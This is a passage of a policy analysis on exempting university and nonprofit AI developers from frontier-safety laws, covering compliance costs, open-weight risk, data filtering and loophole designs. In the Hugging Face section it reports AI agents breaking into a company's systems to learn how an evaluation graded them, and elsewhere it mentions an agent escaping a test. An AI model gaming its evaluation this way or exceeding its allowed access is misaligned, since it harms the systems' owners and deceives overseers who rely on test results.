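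If the estimate of compliance costs in the EU is five times too low, complying would cost more than half as much as the smallest covered training run. A university might then decide to stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations, or not to start. The EU's rules apply regardless of revenue, so the $30 million nonprofit in the earlier examples would have to spend about 7% of its yearly income on compliance even at the lower estimate.

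Donated computing makes the problem worse, because a nonprofit can't use it to pay an auditor. Staffing is also an obstacle, since four compliance specialists would be a minor expense for Google but would add 40% to Marin's full-time staff of ten.

However, public institutions can get help that a start-up might have to buy. Two of Apertus's three outside safety evaluators were government bodies. Another 15 organisations, with about 50 engineers and experts, checked whether the models were ready for practical use. The team also publishes a summary of its training data using the EU's template and a document on transparency and copyright under the Code of Practice. The project can evidently manage the paperwork for the EU's lower tier, but it is less clear whether it could pay for frontier-level testing for weapons risks.

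The cost of compliance is a weak reason to exempt developers for being academic or nonprofit, because a private university with $5 billion in revenue can pay for an audit more easily than many start-ups can.

### Would the rules restrict academic research?

Very few academics could train a model large enough for the rules to apply. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. At the efficiency assumed earlier, four H100-class chips would take almost 200 years to reach the EU's threshold and 2,000 to reach the states'.

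Other surveys describe similar limits. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users across the institutions it covered. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that only 14 of 87 German academic computing clusters were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2025, and only five of those 14 relied mainly on GPUs.

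The few academics who have much more computing power than their peers tend to work at richer institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, used about three-quarters of the computing time on national research machines between 2014 and 2023. An exemption for universities would therefore mainly help those that already have the most resources.

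The rules could still affect other academics by discouraging companies from publishing models, which was the main worry of SB 1047's academic critics. Exempting universities wouldn't solve that problem, because the companies would still be covered.

For a university that does train a frontier model, the duties that matter are those that could stop it from publishing. Most of the state duties can't, because they require the university to disclose information, not to get approval before releasing a model or a paper. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so ordinary scientific disagreement should be safe.

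The safety framework affects publication indirectly. If a large developer's framework rules out releasing a model with certain capabilities, releasing one anyway could lead to a fine. But a university would write its own framework and could change that limit. The EU's rules go further by letting the Commission restrict a model's access to the market.

US courts would probably be much less willing to uphold a ban on publishing research than a condition on releasing weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably algorithms, but probably not model weights. It discusses *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which an academic challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court ruled in 1996 that software can be a form of speech. The appeals court later distinguished code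 written for people to read from code meant only for machines. Weights look more like the second kind, but the case set no binding precedent.

Mark and Scher think a system for approving model releases could survive a legal challenge. Secrecy rules for research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. None of the three state laws imposes an approval system or secrecy rules.

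Disclosure requirements can also raise free-speech problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The safety frameworks might face a similar challenge, but a company could bring it as easily as a university.

Academic freedom has never required scientists to publish everything. Mark and Scher recount how, starting in 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers on nuclear fission before the government required them to. One of the papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly ruled graphite out and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. On a smaller scale, the Apertus team keeps its detailed criteria for the weapons tests private because they could help someone with bad intentions.

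### Does existing university review cover model training?

A model is mostly no less dangerous when its developer is not a business. American universities have ethics boards that review research on human subjects, but training a model on public text usually doesn't count as such research. Even when a project needs approval, under federal rules the board should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could examine how a team treats the volunteers who test a chatbot, but it would have no mandate to consider what criminals might do with the model's weights.

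Biosafety committees have expertise in one of the main risks, but they review laboratory work with pathogens and modified genetic material. A May 2024 federal policy on dangerous biological research encouraged but did not require universities to oversee computer models that could help design pathogens. A year later, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy.

Some universities have voluntarily gone further. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires applicants for certain internal grants to explain how their projects could harm society, and how they would reduce that harm, before they receive any money. This is closer to the review a frontier model needs, but it happens before there is a model to test. Independent nonprofits such as Open Athena may have no comparable committee.

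A university could add computer security experts to its existing biosafety committee and give the committee power to block a model's release. A law could then accept the committee's review as a way to meet its requirements, but having committees for other kinds of research is not a reason to waive those requirements.

### Pathogens and research reactors

US law already regulates dangerous research at universities. The select-agent rules, which cover pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin, apply to academic institutions as well as companies and government agencies. A laboratory must register, have a security plan, get federal clearance for everyone with access and report any theft, loss or release. The main exemptions depend on the material or the activity. For example, small amounts of some toxins are exempt, as are diagnostic laboratories that quickly destroy or transfer what they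 identify.

Public universities get one small concession. The institution and whoever controls it don't need the clearance that private organisations do, but its scientists still need it.

A laboratory accident at Texas A&M University shows why lawmakers might want AI rules to cover universities. The lack of a profit motive didn't prevent the accident or ensure that anyone reported it. In 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from laboratory work, and the university didn't report the infection. Federal officials suspended the university's select-agent research in 2007, after the infection came to light, and the university paid a $1 million fine the next year.

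The Atomic Energy Act is more favourable to research. For research reactors, it directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that safety and national security allow, so that varied research can continue. But this isn't really an exemption based on the operator's status, because companies can also hold research-reactor licences, and all research reactors still need a licence and inspections.

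Research reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones. The most powerful one at an American university, in Missouri, produces 10 megawatts of heat, while a typical commercial power reactor produces about 3,000. The lighter rules therefore apply to a smaller hazard. Compute thresholds already exempt smaller AI models, including nearly all academic ones, but a university model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be as large as a company's.

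Where nuclear regulation does favour nonprofit educational institutions as such, it mainly saves them money. They don't pay the commission's annual fees for their research reactors, but they still have to meet its safety requirements.

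## Does publishing the weights make a model safer or more dangerous?

Publishing the weights can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending mostly on what people can already download. A model weaker than the best open-weight ones adds little danger, and other researchers benefit from having it. The university and nonprofit models released so far are probably all in this group. If a model would be the most capable open one, publishing it is more dangerous than hosting it, because the developer can't withdraw it once it's published. Openness can therefore replace some disclosure duties, but it makes testing before release more important.

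### The benefits of open weights

The broadest recent case for open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated July 24 with about 270 signatories. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Open Athena, the developer of Marin 535B. Many of the companies have a financial interest in open models because they sell chips, cloud computing or software used to run them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

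The letter's signatories argue that open weights let outsiders find a model's flaws, and that they keep a few companies from controlling AI. They also want defenders to have models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and can't easily trace modified versions, but they oppose a ban on open weights and "premature restrictions". None of the laws described so far bans open release. A developer could agree with the whole letter and still think it should test its model before publishing the weights.

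The signatories support their argument about outside scrutiny by comparing open weights with open-source software, where many programmers look for flaws. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. And while software users install the new version once someone fixes a flaw, a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model won't swap it for a safer one. Scrutiny after release therefore mostly helps developers make the next model safer.

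Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, counts some of its own research among the benefits of open weights. Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same, while a company can change or retire a hosted one at any time.

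Repeating an experiment on a model is much easier than repeating its training, which also requires the data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It praises the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus for releasing its weights, data and training code. The scientific argument is therefore stronger for projects like Apertus than for most companies' open models.

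The argument about concentrated power is partly about price. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Low prices help criminals as well as hospitals and small businesses. Open weights also let more people use AI, but they spread control over what gets built less widely, because companies still train the strongest open models.

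### How an open model helped Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a well-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender. AI agents broke into the company's systems, collected credentials and reached some internal datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how staff then tried to work out what the agents had done.

The staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. They first submitted it to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, when the work would usually take days, and the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face's technical follow-up,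 *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), also names GLM-5.2.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it until OpenAI disclosed this, five days after the first account of the attack. The incident counts against the assumption that closed models are safe, since closed models did the damage and an open model helped with the investigation.

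The case is weaker evidence for publishing every model. Hugging Face needed a capable model with fewer restrictions, and a commercial provider could offer one to vetted security teams without publishing the weights. Hugging Face might still have wanted to keep its data in-house, but it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

GLM-5.2's compliance would be just as useful to an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit.

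### What a developer gives up

AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. People can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private machines where nobody else can see how they use it.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that frontier capability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". CrowdStrike had signed the July letter, so a company can evidently support open weights while thinking they can do harm.

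A hosted model's safeguards can also fail, and its provider may not notice misuse, but a provider that does notice can respond. An open developer has to judge correctly, before release, whether to publish the weights, without knowing what people will later learn to do with the model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the added danger that the Commerce Department also considered in its 2024 report. If an open model repeats instructions that anyone can find on the web, publishing it adds little to the danger. Their framework has six steps, which an analyst applies to one kind of misuse at a time:

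1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Consider how well existing defences handle that risk.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found that most studies skipped some of them. They then worked through two cases themselves, finding little evidence at the time that open models had made hacking worse, but good evidence that open image generators had made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people.

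Their finding on hacking is now out of date. The same steps can be applied to GLM-5.3, the much stronger successor to the model Hugging Face used. Suppose the threat is a criminal group that uses GLM-5.3 to break into companies.

Such groups could already hire skilled hackers or use weaker open models, so some risk existed before GLM-5.3. Existing defences include security updates and, for hosted models, monitoring by the provider. GLM-5.3 still seems to have added to what attackers could do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work because of how capable it thought the model was at finding and exploiting flaws.

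Outside tests support that judgment. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

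The most worrying comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

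In cybersecurity, defenders gain from the same AI abilities as attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation. His argument is plausible for a large software company, which can find and fix its own bugs, but less reassuring for a hospital that takes months to install updates.

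There is little evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects signed the July letter, took this as a reason not to ban open models. But attackers rarely disclose which model they used, and Hugging Face couldn't determine this from its own logs.

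By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Researchers found the best-known flaws, in the programming language PHP, during audits with OpenAI's and Google's models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026), so the wave doesn't show that open weights were to blame.

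GLM-5.3 therefore probably added some marginal risk, but nobody can say how much. The same analysis of Apertus would end at the fourth step, because outside testers found it less useful for attacks than open models already available.

### How far behind are open models?

The marginal risk of an open release depends partly on how soon people could get the same abilities elsewhere. Researchers have estimated how far open models trail closed ones by measuring the time between an open model and the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

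To measure overall ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Raschka took the best open models' scores on another combined index and looked for when a publicly available closed model first matched them.

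Others measured hacking ability separately. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 security tasks and also tested longer attacks on simulated networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared that open model with closed ones, both overall and on hacking. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier comes from Lee and Barry (2026), who used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

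| Estimate, all from 2026 | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The best since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | The best available | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Amazon's Ergo | Overall | 6 months |
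| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how much their methods differ. Some of the variation depends on when the gap was measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had come out since. The estimates also mostly leave out companies' internal models, so the gap to the strongest models in existence is larger.

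AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. But an average can hide large differences in what models can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did about half the time.

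Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. This suggests that small, poorly defended networks were already at risk from a model that anyone could download. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

### What follows from a gap of a few months?

Closed developers' safeguards keep an ability from the public for only a few months, until an open model catches up. AISI treats these months as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so a few months can help defenders a lot. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should put more effort into securing computer systems, because they can't keep dangerous models from criminals. That is good advice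 for hacking, where defenders can patch software, but it helps less against biological weapons, because no similar fix exists for people's vulnerability to them.

Open developers can make a related argument, that a rival will soon publish something just as capable. If the rival is two months from releasing an equally dangerous model, publishing first adds only about two months of exposure. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but it relies on a forecast of what the rival will do, and rivals can make the same excuse about each other.

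The comparison with existing models also has a weakness when developers repeat it, because a regulator that looks only at the latest advance could approve every release without considering the total. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average, and Kimi K3, whose weights were due about six weeks later, reached step 17. GLM-5.3 followed a month after that. Each developer could have described its release as a modest advance on the last one, yet in less than three months open models had gone well beyond GLM-5.2.

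Compute thresholds don't solve this problem, because open models often reach a given ability with much less compute. The data behind Edwards and Emberson's analysis include eight prominent open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, each estimated to have used between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations, well below even the EU's threshold. One of them, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, but a speculative estimate suggests it used roughly 11 times as much compute.

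An open-source exemption from the EU's systemic-risk duties would not have affected these eight models unless the Commission had designated them as posing systemic risk. A university that used less efficient methods and crossed 10^25 training operations could face the full duties for a model weaker than these eight. That is a reason to judge the university's model by its abilities, but not a reason to ignore the abilities of open models.

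### Can developers measure the danger before release?

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that a skilled and well-funded attacker would get hold of the model. They trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared these with closed and open models.

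The altered versions did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but an existing open model came close on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what people could do with open models.

Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The review was important because OpenAI designed the study and also wanted to release the model. It would have been more reassuring if the company had acted on all 12 urgent recommendations.

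The study is still a good example of testing for marginal risk, because it examined what an attacker could make the model do instead of how the model refused requests. It can't rule out that someone will later find a better way to bring out dangerous abilities. No catastrophic-risk law required the study. According to the data used by Edwards and Emberson, gpt-oss-120b was trained with 4.9 × 10^24 operations, fewer than Apertus.

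Few universities could repeat OpenAI's study for a frontier model without help, because doing so requires people who know how to train such models and experts in weapons and hacking. A university whose model is well behind the leading open ones could more simply compare it with them on tests of dangerous abilities. If its model scores clearly lower, the university has good evidence that releasing it adds little risk.

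### Can developers build in safeguards that last?

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data.

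The filtered models had much less knowledge of these topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models were also substantially resistant to acquiring the missing knowledge through training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the filter processes each document once regardless of model size. A model the size of Apertus has about ten times as many parameters, so a similar filter would add about 0.1% at most. That would be roughly $12,000 on a $12 million training run, although the staff time to design and check the filter would cost more.

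O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore makes it harder to get expertise from the model alone, but doesn't stop the model from helping someone who already has the right documents. The models in the study were also small, and a more capable one might infer some of the missing knowledge.

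Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can remove texts about dangerous pathogens and still have a useful general model, but many of the skills needed to attack software are also needed to fix it.

Universities and nonprofits are well placed to use this method. Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can filter its original training data, and several noncommercial projects already filter theirs for other reasons, such as quality and copyright. If they publish the filtering code, outsiders can check it, but publishing the removed documents as a collection would defeat the purpose of removing them.

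### Which duties can openness replace?

Openness can replace much of what a law would require a developer to tell its users. Anyone can examine published weights and test how the model behaves, and a good model card covers nearly everything in the short release reports that states require. After release, the developer also doesn't need to arrange access for outside evaluators or protect the weights from theft.

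Publishing the weights can't replace records of what the developer did. An auditor in Illinois, for example, couldn't tell from the weights that a company had ignored a bad test result. This is one reason to agree with the EU's lawmakers that transparency is no substitute for safety work.

Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. The White House framework leaves American open models out of its voluntary pre-release tests. That exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds for a model that would be the most capable open model available.

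A written rule for when not to publish is also more valuable to an open developer than to a closed one, because a closed developer can start with a limited release and expand it. An open developer can do some of this too. Z.ai first gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights while it worked on safety. A two-week delay is short, but a developer that finds a serious problem during it can still cancel the release.

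Security before release matters for the same reason, because a thief could publish the weights before the developer has decided whether to.

Incident reports are worth requiring even though a developer who publishes weights hears of fewer incidents and can't recall the model. A report can warn possible victims and help other developers decide what to publish next.

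## Could an exemption be written without becoming a loophole?

Legislators could write an exemption that companies would struggle to exploit, but it would have to do more than name universities and nonprofits. Companies already work through both, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety law. An exemption that depends on the model's capabilities is harder to exploit, as is a rule that counts the spending of everyone who controls the developer. Any design will still burden some harmless projects or miss some dangerous ones.

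There is no public evidence that a company has used a university or nonprofit to escape a catastrophic-risk law. The laws are new, so this is only mildly reassuring.

### A nonprofit that controls a company

An exemption for nonprofits would have covered OpenAI when it introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015).

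Within four years, OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars, largely for computing. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own any returns above the investors' caps. The company took on most of the staff and continued the nonprofit's research at a faster pace.

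OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%, with staff and other investors holding the rest.

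The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt a release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. This arrangement could make OpenAI more careful than an ordinary company. But at first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing their own work.

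Critics disagree with OpenAI about whether the result is faithful to its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general and calls the outcome much better than the first proposal, but still contrary to the mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for violating its nonprofit structure. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits. The claim that OpenAI's shift from nonprofit to commercial developer was a betrayal therefore remains an allegation. OpenAI created its company years before any of these laws existed, so it wasn't trying to avoid them.

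OpenAI's structure shows why a law needs a broad definition of control. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation controls the board through a special Class N share, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and keep that control. A stock market listing wouldn't necessarily change this, though in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, Revell (2026) reports that OpenAI has put its listing plans on hold. A law that counted only ordinary shares could miss the Foundation's control of the company, whereas the state laws count any direct or indirect control.

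Size tests also need to include affiliates. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year as the country's largest charity by estimated assets. A test that counted only the nonprofit's own bank balance at the start of 2025 would have treated it as a small charity, even though it controlled one of the world's leading AI companies.

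### Joint laboratories and models that leave campus

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, began as a joint project and moved from a university to a company. Researchers at the University of Munich developed it with the company Runway, using computing power supplied by the start-up Stability AI and a dataset of image links compiled by LAION, a German nonprofit. By December 2023, Stability AI said it had taken over "the exclusive development" of the model, according to Fortune (2023). The model was far too small to reach any of the compute thresholds.

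The writer Andy Baio argued that leaving data collection and training to noncommercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2022). The legal news service Law360 reported in 2024 that artists had alleged that LAION had engineers from Stability AI and Google and took money from Stability's chief executive. These claims concern copyright, but a company could use the same division of labour to avoid safety duties.

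A court case against LAION suggests that judges may read a research exemption generously. A photographer sued LAION over its use of his pictures. In September 2024 a Hamburg court held that LAION could rely on a copyright exemption for noncommercial research, and that companies' later use of the free dataset was "irrelevant", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that an appeal court agreed in December 2025 and that the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. LAION's defence didn't rest on the research exemption alone, because the appeal court also applied a general exemption for data mining, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

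The EU directive behind the German clause includes a safeguard that AI legislators could copy. A research organisation doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. This would deny the exemption to a university laboratory that a company controls and whose models it licenses exclusively. A company-controlled laboratory that published everything could still qualify, because nobody would have preferential access.

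At frontier scale, a university training a model and then licensing it to a company remains hypothetical. New York's dropped transfer rule would have covered an outright sale but not an exclusive licence. The New York State Legislature's 2025 bill also dealt with distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If a law's threshold is based only on a model's own training compute, a company could distil an exempt university's frontier model into one that falls below it.

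The bill classed such a distilled model as a frontier model, but a company that spent only $10 million, all of it on distilling a university's model, would still have stayed under the bill's $100 million spending threshold and escaped the main duties.

### Free weights and paid hosting

Many companies, including Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, publish a model's weights and charge for access to a copy on their own servers. This is a normal way to make money from an open model, and it becomes a loophole only when a law exempts open models from safety work.

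The EU's monetisation conditions permit most versions of a business that publishes a model and sells hosted access to it, but systemic-risk models don't get the open-source exemption anyway. The White House framework, as described in August 2026, is easier to exploit because an American company could publish a model without the voluntary review and then sell hosted access to it. No company is known to have published weights for this reason.

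Dean Ball separates the two kinds of access in a draft federal statute. Ball, in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, defines a "distribution mode" as the way a developer provides a model, and lists four:

- **Open-weights release**, which lets people download the parameters.
- **Open-source release**, which adds the code and training data and uses a recognised open-source licence.
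- **Hosted inference**, which gives people access through a website or programming interface.
- **On-device distribution**, which the draft doesn't explain further but presumably means supplying the model to run on the user's own device.

When someone sues over harm from a model, the court should consider how the model was distributed and whether anyone had "material control" over it. Material control means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company usually has such control over a copy it hosts, but not over one that someone else has downloaded.

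The draft sets no presumption about whether an open developer is liable, so a court could find one careless for publishing a dangerous model even though it couldn't control the copies. Whether a developer must publish a safety framework also depends on spending, not on how it releases its model.

### A company with a nonprofit shell

A third hypothetical developer, Company C, helps to compare the designs, alongside Developer A (the rich private university) and Developer B (the small nonprofit). Company C has $20 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI. It sets up a nonprofit, chooses the nonprofit's board and donates the computing. Training each of the three models takes 2 × 10^26 operations, worth about $360 million. A, B and C's nonprofit publish their models' weights, and C sells hosted access to its nonprofit's model.

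| Design | Developer A | Developer B | C's nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt universities and nonprofits | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Exempt research | Exempt during research, doubtful after release | Same | Same |
| End the exemption at release or transfer | Exempt until then | Same | Same |
| Exempt weaker models | Depends on test results | Same | Same |
| Drop only the paperwork | Owes incident reports and security | Same | Same, unless the law counts C's size |
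| Cover only large spenders | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, if the law counts affiliates |

### Exempting research until release

An exemption that depends on research, like those in the EU and New York, doesn't cover a university's commercial services.

Company C can get around this by dividing the work. Its nonprofit only trains and publishes the model, which looks like research, and C sells access to it. Under the state laws, C's sales wouldn't make it a frontier developer, because C didn't train the model. Legislators could close this gap by also treating a company as the developer if it pays for a training run and sells access to the resulting model.

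An exemption limited strictly to research would subject a university to the rules if it let a hospital use a harmless model to treat patients. It would also exempt a dangerous model that stayed in the laboratory, even though a thief could copy its weights or an AI agent could escape from a test.

Ending the exemption at release makes C's arrangement much less useful. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act works roughly this way, and New York's 2025 bill had a similar rule for transfers. A stronger version would also end the exemption when a developer grants an exclusive licence or lets a company distil the model.

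Tests are of limited use once anyone can download the weights, so the law could, for example, require a developer to submit test results a month before release. This would burden B even if its model were weaker than many already available to download. It would also not cover dangers that arise before release, including from C's engineers using the model inside the nonprofit, unless the law treated their access as a transfer.

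### Exempting weaker models

California's legislature included this design in SB 1047 as the limited duty exemption, then removed it. The EU still lets a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. C would gain little from its nonprofit under such a rule, because the exemption wouldn't depend on who trained the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws that apply only once a model has dangerous properties, because developers would have a reason not to look for them. The objection is weaker if developers must prove that their models are safe enough to exempt, since a developer that did no testing would remain covered. A developer could still test half-heartedly, so the regulator should choose the tests or have someone else run them.

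They also point out that dangerous properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer could therefore get only a provisional exemption before training and would have to confirm it afterwards.

If the law used general benchmarks, this design would burden a university whose model beat the comparison model at a harmless skill, such as translation. Testing only for dangerous abilities would avoid this. The exemption would also wrongly cover a model that seemed weak until someone gave it better tools. A fixed comparison model would keep the standard from loosening with each stronger open release, though the regulator would sometimes need to replace it.

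### Dropping only the paperwork

The states' lower tier comes closest to this approach, but it doesn't require developers to protect their weights, so a legislature would have to add that duty.

The remaining duties would be fairly cheap for A and B. C could still use its nonprofit to avoid the framework and audit requirements, unless the law counted C's revenue, as the state laws do.

This design keeps some of the duties that are less useful for open developers. A volunteer project might have to pay for strong security around harmless weights that it planned to publish a month later, while another developer could legally publish a dangerous model without testing it. Requiring a test before release would fix the second problem, but testing is one of the more expensive duties.

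### Counting the developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause sets the threshold at $1 billion of AI research spending a year. Ball's draft statute and the FRONTIER Act both use a lower threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year.

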